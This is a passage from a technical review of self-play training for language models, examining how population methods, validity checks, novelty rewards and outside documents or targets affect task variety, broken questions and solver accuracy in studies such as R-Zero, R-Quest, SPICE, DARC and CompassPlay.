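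AC/DC describes each model by a list with a 1 for every task it solves and a 0 for every task it doesn't. It favors models whose lists differ from those of better-performing models, so a weaker model can survive if it solves unusual tasks. At the end, AC/DC selects three or eight models that together solve as many of the synthetic tasks as possible.

The researchers use "coverage" to mean the share of benchmark questions that at least one selected model answers correctly. This measure describes the solvers, unlike behavioral coverage, which describes the prompt set. It also rises with the number of attempts, even when they all come from one model, so the fairest baseline is a single general-purpose model with the same number of attempts. The table gives the results for eight models as differences in percentage points.

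| Model family | Coverage, compared with eight attempts by one model | Coverage, compared with one attempt by GPT-4o | One selected answer, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | −1.04 | +2.05 | −8.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.61 | +6.95 | −4.21 |
| Qwen3 14B | +1.54 | +10.71 | −1.02 |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | +7.04 | −7.72 | −14.62 |
| Average | +2.04 | +2.99 | −7.17 |

Dai and colleagues emphasize that their eight models covered more questions than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o had only one attempt. Most of the average gain over eight attempts by one model comes from DeepSeek, and the three Qwen families gained only about 0.4 points on average. When the system had to select a single answer, every family did worse than GPT-4o.

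The best evidence for evolving the tasks is that, with eight models, changing the tasks during evolution improved performance by 3.62 points over evolving the models on a fixed set of synthetic tasks. Three expert reviewers examined 47 of the generated tasks and rated 97.8% as correct. They rated 68.9% as unlike standard benchmarks, compared with 10.2% of the tasks from those benchmarks.

AC/DC never trains the scientist, so we can't tell from these results whether a population would keep a trained proposer from narrowing its range of tasks. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed scientist limits the range of tasks and that merging mostly recombines what the original models already know.

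### What a population adds

These systems keep many tasks, and most also keep many solvers. Self-play with language models usually has only one proposer and one solver, so a template that gains an advantage can spread through the whole prompt set. Dineen and colleagues point out that self-play in games such as StarCraft often exposes an agent to a broader mix of opponents, which helps reduce cycling and narrow strategies.

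Simply adding more models may not produce more variety. *PopGen* (2026) tested independently trained agents that had to meet at one of four landmarks. Each agent settled on a single landmark, and groups of four agents covered 2.8 landmarks on average. If every agent had picked a landmark at random, the expected number would be 4 × (1 − 0.75⁴), or about 2.7. Training the agents separately therefore produced about as much variety as random choice. In one of the five groups, all four agents chose the same landmark.

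Several proposers trained from one base model could do worse than random choice, because they would have the same initial preferences and the same reward. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a group of agents with evolving roles became clones of one another. They all ran on the same frozen 7-billion-parameter model.

The way a system uses its population also matters. In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) evolved reward functions for a card game and three simulated control tasks, and trained an agent on each reward. A language model planner received every agent's score under every reward and chose what to try next. The final populations were 1.8 times as diverse as those of a version without the planner, and 2.5 times as diverse as those of a version that wrote each reward independently. All three versions kept populations,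 so the difference can't come from just having a population. However, the planner also received the diversity score that the researchers used to compare the versions, and population sizes could differ.

A varied population doesn't automatically produce one broadly capable solver either. *The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a run in which a population of coding agents collectively solved nine more of 60 tasks than its best member. POET and OMNI-EPIC train a specialist for each task, so a developer who wants a single model would still have to combine what the specialists learned.

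Evolving tasks and solvers together takes a lot of computing. One POET run took about 10 days on 256 processor cores, or roughly 61,000 core-hours. An Enhanced POET run took 12 days on 750 cores, or 216,000 core-hours, for robots controlled by very small networks. Comparing tasks by how they rank solvers also takes a lot of computing. R-Zero's solver writes 80,000 answers to screen 8,000 questions, and ten solvers would write 800,000.

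*PopuLoRA* (2026) reduces the memory a population needs by giving each proposer and solver a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on top of one shared model. Each adapter takes up only tens of megabytes, compared with tens of gigabytes for the shared model. Each adapter still needs its own training, so with a fixed training budget, a larger population leaves less for each member.

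## Keeping out questions that are varied but broken

Archives and populations can keep a self-play loop from generating the same few kinds of question, but most measures of variety don't show whether a question has an answer. So a solver may get worse because its questions have become less varied, because more of them are *ill posed*, or both. An ill-posed question contradicts itself, leaves out something the solver needs, or has several reasonable answers.

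The two problems are easy to confuse because a broken question can look new. In *R-Diverse*, Li and colleagues use a coding model to turn questions into programs. They tell it not to complain about flawed questions and to write code for the most likely intended meaning. One of their examples asks for a velocity and gives a distance, a voltage and a time, and the sample answer divides the distance by the time. Overlooking flaws makes sense for comparing questions, but it gives a broken question a normal-looking program. If that program is unlike those in the archive, the question counts as new.

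### How the difficulty window favors broken questions

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Among the round-five questions that passed the difficulty window of 0.3 to 0.8, only 27.64% were valid, which implies that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one.

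The window is supposed to do the opposite. *V-Zero* (2026), which trains models on questions about images, uses the same window partly to remove ambiguous and unsolvable problems. Mishra relies on a similar window in *Prism*. The window would remove such problems if the solver's answers to them scattered widely, but many ill-posed questions have only two or three tempting answers.

Suppose a question asks for the area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20. The area could be anything up to 25. If six of the solver's ten answers are 25, which is correct only for a square, the self-consistency is 0.6. The question passes, and R-Zero's difficulty reward for it is 0.8. A sound question that the solver gets right nine times out of ten falls outside the window, and its difficulty reward is only 0.2.

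The bias could also grow during training. As the solver improves, it answers more of the sound questions consistently, and those questions leave the window. Broken questions like the rectangle one can remain, because even a better solver can't determine the area.

Few of the broken questions were gibberish. Li and colleagues sorted 1,317 invalid questions from R-Zero's training sets by their main flaw:

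- 28.9% contained a contradiction.
- 27.5% had no solution.
- 23.9% were ambiguous.
- 13.7% lacked necessary information.
- 5.5% were poorly formed, and the rest had other flaws.

A check for odd text or bad formatting would therefore miss most of them. The researchers also told GPT-5.6 Sol to put questions it couldn't judge reliably in a separate category, which they counted as invalid. The invalid count may therefore include a few questions that are sound but very hard.

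### Repairing the broken questions

R-Zero's questions also became more repetitive over these rounds, so the fall in validity doesn't by itself show that broken questions harmed the solver. To test whether broken questions do harm, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the first version, and GPT-5.6 Sol repaired them for the second, keeping the subject and changing the difficulty as little as possible.

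The two models performed similarly at first and then diverged. The final average on seven mathematics benchmarks was 46.54 with the original questions and 49.91 with the repaired ones. The untrained model scored 46.17, so training on the original questions had barely improved the average by the end.

Narrowing can't easily explain this difference, because the two sets had the same number of questions on much the same subjects. But a much stronger model made the repairs, and it could have made the questions more instructive in other ways. The harm could also be greater in R-Zero's loop, where 72% of the filtered questions were invalid by round five, compared with 40% of the original set.

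### R-Quest's checks for validity and novelty

R-Quest, the method that Li and colleagues propose, adds both kinds of check to R-Zero's loop. It calculates the proposer's reward in three steps:

1. The solver attempts the question nine times, with instructions to answer INVALID if the question itself has a flaw. If more than half of the responses are INVALID, the reward is ½ minus their share. Seven out of nine would give about −0.28.
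2. If the question passes, the solver answers it ten more times under ordinary instructions, and the program calculates the difficulty reward as in R-Diverse.
3. A frozen copy of the base model compares the question with eight others from its batch, and any match in type makes the reward zero.

The validity check also filters the solver's training questions. The novelty check affects only the proposer's reward.

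Before self-play starts, the solver learns to reject flawed questions by training on 1,943 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol labeled. It earns 1 for a correct answer or a correct rejection, loses 0.5 for rejecting a valid question, and generally earns 0 otherwise. The penalty is meant to stop the solver from rejecting questions just because they are hard, but it may be too small. Suppose a question is equally likely to be valid or invalid, and the solver would answer it correctly 40% of the time if it were valid. Rejecting the question then earns more on average (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) than answering it (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2).

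The solver does seem to reject too many valid questions. By round ten, it correctly rejected 86.4% of the invalid questions in a held-out set. Its balanced accuracy, which averages this figure with the share of valid questions it accepted, was 72.9%, so it accepted only about 60% of the valid ones. These figures are for a single response per question. The vote of nine may do somewhat better, but it probably still discards many valid questions.

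The novelty check compares each question with *K* others from its batch, and the question passes only if the judge calls none of them the same type. If the judge would call a share *p* of the other questions in the batch the same type, the question passes with a probability of about (1 − *p*)ᴷ. The table uses R-Quest's eight comparisons and a full batch of 2,048 questions.

| Share of the batch | Questions of this type | Chance that each passes | Expected number that pass |
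|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 92% | 19 |
| 5% | 102 | 66% | 68 |
| 10% | 205 | 43% | 88 |
| 30% | 614 | 6% | 35 |

The number of questions of one type that pass is highest when that type makes up one ninth of the batch. Beyond that, writing more questions of the type reduces the number that earn a reward. This deters repetition much more strongly than R-Zero's repetition penalty.

Sampling eight comparisons per question also cuts the number of judgments to about 16,000, from the roughly 2.1 million needed to compare every pair in the batch. But the judge's mistakes accumulate over the eight comparisons, so if it wrongly matched a new question with 5% of the others, the question would fail about a third of the time.

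The check compares questions only within a batch, so it can't detect a type that returns in a later round. Even so, the five largest types made up 24% of the solver's training questions in round five, compared with 69% in R-Zero.

### Ten rounds with and without each check

Li and colleagues ran R-Quest on Qwen3-4B-Base for ten rounds, then repeated the training without each check in turn. The scores are averages across the seven mathematics benchmarks.

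| Version | Best score in the first five rounds | Result over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| R-Quest | 51.64 | Reaches 51.92 in round ten, its highest score |
| Without the novelty check | 51.02 | Declines mildly but stays above the untrained model |
| Without the validity check | 50.27 | Collapses in the later rounds |
| R-Zero, with neither check | 49.10 | Falls to 34.60, well below the untrained model |

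Performance still collapsed when the loop checked questions only for novelty. It did not collapse when the loop checked only for validity, which suggests that broken questions contributed more to the collapse than repeated ones did. Checking for novelty still helped, since the full method, which checked for both, scored highest.

In mathematics, the validity check helped only if the judge kept learning. When the researchers froze the judge after its initial training, the best score was 49.93, slightly lower than with no validity check. On code and general reasoning, a frozen judge still gave better results than no judge.

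R-Quest's stability could also be partly due to the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol labeled, which supply a tenth of the solver's training set in every round. The valid ones have reviewed answers. The released version of R-Zero doesn't use such data. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiments on model collapse, keeping 10% of the original data was enough to limit the damage, so a steady tenth of reliable data might help here too.

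Broken questions also can't explain all of R-Zero's decline. Its share of valid questions was 49.0% in round ten, higher than in round five, yet its solver had become much worse. R-Zero trains its solver on the majority answer, which was correct for only 2.06% of the valid questions from round ten, compared with 54.69% in R-Quest.

*AERO* (2026), which presents another self-play method, reports that the accuracy of majority answers fell to 35.06% by the fifth round and attributes the fall to harder questions. Invalid questions would also lower this accuracy, because they have no correct answer to match. The R-Quest comparison excludes invalid questions, so it shows that labels can get worse even when the questions are valid. It doesn't rule out that earlier training on broken questions damaged the solver that produces those labels.

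### A smaller gain for R-Diverse

Li and colleagues also reran the two main novelty methods. Over five rounds with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, R-Diverse's best score was 49.82 and OCNR's was 49.57, compared with 49.10 for R-Zero. R-Diverse therefore led R-Zero by 0.72 points, whereas Li and colleagues had reported a lead of 3.52 points in the original *R-Diverse* experiments.

The two studies differ in several ways:

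- The untrained model scored 42.58 in the original study and 46.17 in the rerun, on benchmarks with the same names. The original used GPT-4o to check answers, while the rerun used Qwen3-32B.
- The rerun followed R-Diverse's published description and built it within R-Zero's framework, so details of the original code may be missing.
- The proposer's updates used a batch size of 128 in the original and 4 in the rerun.

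A lead of 0.72 points is also small compared with how much these scores ordinarily vary. In the original R-Diverse run, the AIME 2025 score rose from 2.2 in round two to 16.0 in round four, which by itself raises the seven-benchmark average by about two points. Each study also favors the method its own researchers proposed. Together, the studies suggest that novelty pressure helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

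### Checks that don't rely on a vote about validity

R-Quest still uses a language model to judge whether a question makes sense. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) instead tests whether a model reaches the same answer without being told what the question's writer intended, and whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded. Rewording can expose an ambiguity, but a contradictory question will pass if the model makes the same mistake on every version. *Search Self-play* (2025) trains agents that look up information. It gives the solver the documents the proposer found and checks whether the solver can answer the question from them.

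Some areas of mathematics allow an exact check. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a proposer to write integration problems together with their solutions. A program differentiates each solution to check that it matches the problem. If the solution matches, the proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate. Otherwise, the reward is zero. Without this condition, an unanswerable problem would earn the highest reward, since the solver would always fail.

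The proposer learned to write valid problems before it learned to write difficult ones. At the start of training, 30.6% of its problems had a correct solution, and the solver's success rate on those valid problems was 36.2%. After 50 steps, 65.2% of the problems were valid, but they had become slightly easier, and the solver's success rate had risen to 42.0%. By step 200, it had fallen to 17.6%.

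After three rounds, the solver scored 51.0% on a set of competition integrals, up from 28.8% before training. A rerun of R-Zero never exceeded 31.9%. However, Lai and colleagues gave their proposer textbook material and worked demonstrations, which R-Zero doesn't use. Ordinary reinforcement learning that included the demonstration data reached 42.9%, so a fairer estimate of the method's advantage is about 8 points.

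Even an exact check doesn't produce variety. In one sample from the first round, 249 valid problems contained only 102 different integrals. The proposer had written ten problems from each starting function, so some repetition was likely, and the validity check did nothing to discourage it.

### Removing the gate from a coding loop

For code, a Python interpreter can serve as the validity gate. In *Absolute Zero*, it rejects programs that fail to run or give inconsistent outputs. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues tested what happens without this gate. The same Qwen3-4B-Base model wrote short programs and predicted their outputs. With the gate off, any response in a readable format could enter the training pool.

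The researchers also varied the rewards. They rewarded the solver either for matching the program's true output or for agreeing with its other answers to the same task. The proposer's reward was one minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose expressions combine two integers using 15 operations. Every accepted expression evaluates to exactly one integer, so no task can be ambiguous. The table gives the accuracy of the trained models.

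| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
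| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the artificial language. In Python, the model learned in every run with the gate on, and its accuracy fell almost to zero in every run with the gate off.

The Python runs failed in two ways. When the solver earned rewards for agreement, it learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps, its reward was close to the maximum while its true accuracy was close to zero. When the solver earned rewards for the true output, the training pool filled with programs whose output wasn't predictable, for instance because it depended on Python's random ordering of certain data. In the artificial language, which has no such programs, the solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy.

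Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more for stability than the reward, but their results support only the narrower claim that none of the rewards they tried could make up for having no gate in Python. They removed the gate completely but tried only reasonable rewards. A sufficiently bad reward might cause a collapse even with a strict gate.

They use "collapse" to mean a fall in accuracy (performance collapse), not narrowing. They didn't measure the variety of the programs, and removing the gate may have increased it by admitting kinds of program the gate would have rejected. The experiment shows that broken tasks can ruin a solver's accuracy, but it doesn't show whether narrowing played any part.

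### Letting some broken tasks through

To find out how strict the gate has to be, the researchers let through a fixed share of the failed programs, called the *leak rate*. It differs from the share of broken tasks in training. If half of all proposed programs failed, a leak rate of 0.4 would mean about 29% of the admitted tasks were broken.

They tested seven leak rates from 0 to 1, using agreement as the solver's reward. At a leak rate of 0.05, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test accuracy barely changed. Between leak rates of 0.20 and 0.40, test accuracy on predicting outputs fell from 0.651 to 0.004. The early rise in the gap could therefore serve as a warning, at least where an interpreter can supply the true answers.

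Much of the damage did not show in a broader average that included other tests. At a leak rate of 0.40, this average was 0.329, slightly above its value before training. With a strict gate it reached 0.619, so the leak had already removed nearly all of the improvement.

But even with a strict gate, the loop ran short of useful tasks. Late in training, only about 0.7% of the proposer's output qualified for the training pool, or roughly one of the 128 tasks proposed at each step. Accuracy rose quickly for the first 160 steps, more slowly until about step 440 as the solver reused old tasks, and then leveled off.

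Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage mainly to the difficulty window, since most proposals were too easy or too hard for the solver. This pattern could come from a proposer that kept writing a few kinds of program the solver had mastered, or from one that wrote a wide variety of programs, nearly all of them too easy. Sorting the rejected programs by type would help distinguish the two.

Loosening the gate didn't solve the problem. Small leaks left the share of qualifying tasks about the same, and the share rose only at leak rates where the solver had already collapsed. The researchers also tried keeping the gate strict for 150 steps and then raising the leak rate to 0.05. That solver performed about as well as the strictly gated one until step 400, but by step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strictly gated solver. They suggest occasionally bringing in tasks from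 outside the loop instead.

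## Bringing in targets and texts from outside the loop

Outside material could help a self-play loop by supplying information the model lacks or by directing the proposer to parts of the task space it would otherwise neglect. A document about volcanoes might do both, while a list of subjects that includes geology mostly directs the proposer.

### Whether a closed loop can learn anything new

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu and colleagues argue that a loop with no outside input can only rearrange what the model's weights already hold. Transforming a fixed source can't add information, as Shannon defined it, so a closed loop should have a limit however good its rewards are.

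The usual reply, which Liu and colleagues partly accept, is that a model with limited computing power can't easily work out everything its weights imply. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. A proposer could choose the primes and give the solver only their product. A solver with unlimited time could factor it without new information, but a real one might learn a useful method by trying.

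Liu and colleagues express this with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Let *X* be a random input of *n* bits and *Y* the function's output. With unlimited computation, each determines the other and no uncertainty remains in either direction. For a learner with a practical limit on computation,

uncertainty about *X* given *Y* − uncertainty about *Y* given *X* ≥ *c* · log *n*

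where *c* is a constant. Training can turn some of this extra uncertainty into skill, but only if there is a method within the solver's reach. The function in the formula is an extreme case that no efficient method can reverse, so practicing on it would teach the solver nothing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a gap this large looks like random noise to the solver.

The two arguments lead to different predictions. If missing information is the main limit, a closed loop should level off until new material arrives, and better rewards should only change how soon it does so. If computation matters more, the loop should keep improving wherever questions are easy to write and check but hard to answer, as in mathematics and code. It should gain little from grammar correction, where Liu and colleagues see almost no gap between proposing a problem and solving it.

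We can't predict from either argument which topics the proposer will write about. A model could have plenty of information about geometry, and enough computing power to learn from geometry problems, but still write only algebra problems. Outside material could therefore improve coverage even if it gave the model no new information.

### Unsolved theorems as targets

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, gave the proposer a fixed set of problems to work toward. Their targets are 3,323 theorems written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The proposer and solver start from the same 7-billion-parameter theorem-proving model, and a third copy acts as a *guide* that scores the proposer's work. Each round has four steps:

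1. For each target the solver hasn't proved yet, the proposer reads the target and writes a related theorem that should be easier to prove.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide scores each new theorem for relevance to its target and for clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out theorems it proved in more than half of its attempts. The proposer trains on the guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score.

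The difficulty score is one minus the solver's success rate. It is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The guide's score is:

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the theorem's conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the overall score is 0. The table shows the scores for three invented theorems, each of which the solver proves in two of eight attempts.

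| | Useful, clear theorem | Unrelated, very simple theorem | Useful, convoluted theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Complexity | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guide's score | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Difficulty score | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Proposer's reward | 4.5 | 3 | 0 |

The unrelated theorem still earns two thirds as much as the useful one, so the guide discourages convoluted conclusions much more strongly than irrelevance.

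Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets solved over time and extrapolated it to unlimited training. The estimated ceiling was 7% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. They also report that their model solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover. But the larger model had only four attempts per target, while the smaller one had eight in every round for about 200 rounds.

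They then removed parts of the method:

| Version | Proposer sees targets | Guide | Proposer trains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Estimated ceiling of 67.1% |
| Without the guide | Yes | No | Yes | Estimated ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than without the guide, but better than ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Without targets | No | No | Yes | No better than ordinary reinforcement learning |

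The run in which the proposer couldn't see the targets also lacked the guide, so the fairest comparison is with the run that lacked only the guide. In both runs, the solver practiced on all 3,323 targets. The proposer's theorems helped only when the proposer could see those targets, which is good evidence that outside material can help by giving the proposer direction.

Without the guide, over 80% of the new theorems eventually had either-or conclusions, compared with less than 10% of the targets. Their conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the average length. An either-or statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so the proposer could make a theorem longer without adding much mathematics. Each theorem started from a different target, so varied targets weren't enough to keep the theorems varied in form.

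The guide raised the estimated ceiling by only 1.6 percentage points, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. They also read theorems from a long trial run and changed the guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found. The final instructions explicitly name either-or conclusions, so the rarity of these conclusions in the full method is partly due to human judgment.

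Freezing the proposer avoided the drift toward convoluted theorems, but the solver soon mastered most of what the proposer wrote.

The proposer can also stop learning when the solver's answers lose variety. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a method related to GRPO, its attempts became so predictable that it tended to prove a theorem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Adding the new theorems then worked no better than using CISPO on the targets alone.

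### Questions drawn from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses documents instead of targets. At each step, a program chooses passages at random from 20,000 documents on mathematics and general subjects. The proposer writes a question about a passage and takes the answer from the text. The solver, the same model in another role, has to answer without seeing the passage. The answer key therefore doesn't depend on a vote among the solver's answers, though the proposer can still misread the text.

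This gives the proposer much less control over topics. The program chooses the passages and keeps one valid question from each, so the mix of topics should stay close to the mix in the documents, unless some documents rarely produce valid questions. But the proposer could still narrow the *type* of question, for instance by asking for a percentage change whether the passage is about volcanoes or banking.

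SPICE raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and general reasoning from 35.8 to 44.9. In tests that paired proposers and solvers from different stages of training, a fixed early solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% on questions from later proposers, while later solvers raised the success rate on an early proposer's questions from 55% to 85%. Improvement was limited without documents and slower with a frozen proposer.

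The *SPICE* paper calls its documents a "near-inexhaustible" source, but the training run draws 128 passages in each of 640 steps, or about four per document in total. In their paper on learnable information, Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed collection only postpones the limit because the loop eventually reuses the same material, but also that one document can support harder questions as the solver improves. Four draws per document are too few to test which effect is stronger.

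*DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) also uses 20,000 documents, but finishes training the proposer before training the solver, because the proposer in an ordinary loop has a moving target. If its questions are slightly too hard, the reward pushes it toward easier ones. The solver may then improve so much that even the original questions are too easy, in which case the push has made the mismatch worse.

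Fan and colleagues found signs of this when they reran R-Zero. The third proposer wrote harder questions, the fourth wrote questions that were easier for every solver, and the fifth wrote harder ones again. These swings could help explain why other studies disagree about whether R-Zero's questions get harder or easier.

In DARC, the proposer receives a document and a target success rate of 80%, 50% or 20%, and writes a question. Its reward is one minus the distance between the target and a fixed solver's success rate, or −1 if a judge finds that the question doesn't come from the document. Once trained, the proposer writes the whole prompt set, and the solver works through it from easy to hard. The answer key is a majority vote among answers the solver gives while reading the document.

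The proposer doesn't change after it starts writing questions for the solver, so its questions can't narrow from round to round, though they could still be narrow from the start.

| Version of DARC, 4-billion-parameter model | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66.7 | 34.1 |
| Answer key made without documents | 65.0 | 33.6 |
| General-purpose model as proposer | 65.5 | 32.7 |
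| Easy questions only | 65.3 | 32.7 |
| Ordinary text prediction on the same documents | 62.9 | 31.3 |
| Before training | 53.1 | 27.9 |

The proposer had the documents in all of these versions, so the comparison doesn't show how much they improved the questions. Their benefit to the answer key was small. On questions where reading the document changed the base model's performance, the change was an improvement in only 50.9% of cases, and in 39.2% when the document was longer than 5,000 tokens.

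Learning only to predict the documents' text produced 9.8 of DARC's 13.6-point gain in mathematics with this model, and 2.2 of 7.8 points with the 8-billion-parameter model. This fits the claim that a model benefits from outside information, though practice with any mathematical text might have helped the smaller model. The rest of each gain depended on turning the documents into questions.

### Human examples and topic bias

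*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* introduces R-Few, which needs less human material. The proposer receives zero to five examples from a human-labeled pool before it writes a question. The pool is a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The solver also trains on questions from the pool.

The researchers tracked variety by counting different word pairs, which measures only wording. R-Zero's score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then rose as its questions became much longer. The researchers attribute the rise to length, since longer questions contain more different word pairs. R-Few's score and question length stayed stable.

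One objection is that examples bias the proposer toward their own topics, and the researchers' results give this some support. They drew the human examples from one subject at a time and tested the trained models on several subjects. Examples generally helped most in their own subject, although mathematics examples helped broadly. The researchers present this as a way to control what the model learns, but leaving a subject out of the examples could also leave the model weaker in it.

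This experiment measured the solver's accuracy, not the topics of the proposer's questions. The solver also trained directly on the human examples, so some of the effect may not have come through the proposer. R-Few also limits the examples' influence by sometimes showing the proposer none. If each number from zero to five is equally likely, this happens for one prompt in six. The paper describes an extra reward for resembling the human examples, which would strengthen their influence, but its printed reward formula omits this reward.

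The next table compares average scores on nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks. General-Reasoner is a model trained on all of WebInstruct.

| Method | Outside material | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
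| SPICE, original result | 20,000 documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| SPICE, rerun by Fan and colleagues | 20,000 documents | 50.2 | 53.9 |
| DARC | 20,000 documents | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| General-Reasoner | About 232,000 human examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Every method with outside material beats R-Zero in this table, but R-Zero's score differs a lot between studies. The table's 4-billion-parameter R-Zero model averages 61.1 on the five mathematics benchmarks, while R-Zero averaged 65.3 on them in the rerun that Mishra compared with Prism. That is higher than SPICE or either version of R-Few and only 1.4 points below DARC. The size of the advantage in mathematics is therefore uncertain, although the test settings may have differed.

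### Drawing a specification before each task

Tool-R0, by Acikgoz and colleagues, uses no documents or examples. Before the proposer writes a task, a program randomly picks a specification that the task must fit: a domain, a conversation format, the number of available tools and the number of calls in the correct answer. The program picks each of the 32 domains, such as finance, weather and travel, with equal probability.

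This addresses the problem with repeated sampling, because the proposer's preference for some domains no longer affects how often it has to write about them. In 10,000 candidate tasks, each domain comes up about 312 times. The program later filters the candidates down to 2,000 while trying to preserve the mix of domains. But the tasks could still narrow *within* a domain, for example if nearly every finance task were a currency conversion.

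Acikgoz and colleagues say they consistently saw repetitive, narrow tasks without such constraints. Their published ablations don't include a run without specifications, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Freezing the proposer lowered the solver's average accuracy from 47.84% to 41.65%, so training the proposer helped even though the program was already choosing the domains.

The researchers also compared embeddings of the training tasks with those of five test benchmarks. On average, Tool-R0's tasks were closer to the benchmarks than several human-curated training sets were, and their closeness varied less across the five. The researchers credit self-play for this broader coverage. But they chose the numbers of available tools partly to mimic evaluation benchmarks, so some of the similarity may come from the specification.

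Covering every domain didn't keep the smaller models from plateauing. Over five rounds, they usually peaked around the third, while the 3-billion-parameter model kept improving. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that the smaller models reached a "knowledge boundary" and that a stronger teacher could supply what they lacked. The plateau fits the closed-loop argument, since a specification gives the proposer direction but almost no new information. It also fits a simpler explanation, that small models have less capacity to learn.

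### When the proposer copies its reference

*CompassPlay* (2026) builds the target into the proposer's reward. It computes two gradients for the solver, one from the proposed task and a verified solution, and one from reference tasks. The reward is the cosine of the angle between these gradients. The reward is 1 if both would change the weights in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated.

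In one experiment, the researchers used this reward in *Absolute Zero*'s coding loop, with 32 human-written mathematics problems as the reference. The proposer never saw these problems. Average accuracy was 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, up from 56.9% and 47.7% with the original difficulty reward. The mathematics result is less certain because its standard deviation across three runs was 2.9 points.

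A second experiment used Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 theorems. The proposer saw a theorem the solver had already proved, and the proof of that same theorem supplied the reference gradient. The proposer learned to match this gradient very closely by copying the theorem. By round 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for the reward were near-copies, compared with less than 1% under a difficulty reward. In a check at round 39, 77.5% differed from the original only in names and spacing.

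To discourage copying, the researchers multiplied the reward by one minus the overlap between the two theorems. Overlap is the number of distinct tokens the theorems share, divided by the number that appear in either one. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.95 gets a reward of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. A more original theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.4 gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. With this change, near-copies stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150.

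| Proposer's reward | Near-copies in round 115 | Extra targets solved, compared with a difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the reference | 71.2% | +3.1 |
| Novelty alone | 0% | −7.9 |
| Matching the reference and novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

The last column is an average over rounds 15 to 115. Rewarding novelty alone prevented copying but led to fewer solved targets than the difficulty reward, so the proposer needed both novelty and direction. These differences are small for a set of 3,323 theorems, and each method ran only once. By round 150, the run with the combined reward had solved 2,031 targets, and the run with the difficulty reward had solved 2,010. The combined reward had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching 2,010 targets with 40% less computing time.

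Bailey and colleagues' design gives some protection against copying because it shows the proposer unsolved theorems. If the solver still can't prove the original, it can't prove a copy either, and the proposer gets no reward. In CompassPlay's coding experiment, the researchers left the reference out of the prompt, so the proposer couldn't copy it.

### Coverage inherited from the source

The drawback of an anchor is that somebody has to choose it. Tool-R0's equal weights, for example, require as many tasks about insurance as about web search, regardless of what people will ask the model to do. Its list of 32 domains doesn't include farming, so farming tasks will appear only if they fit another domain. Prism's fixed clusters have the same limitation.

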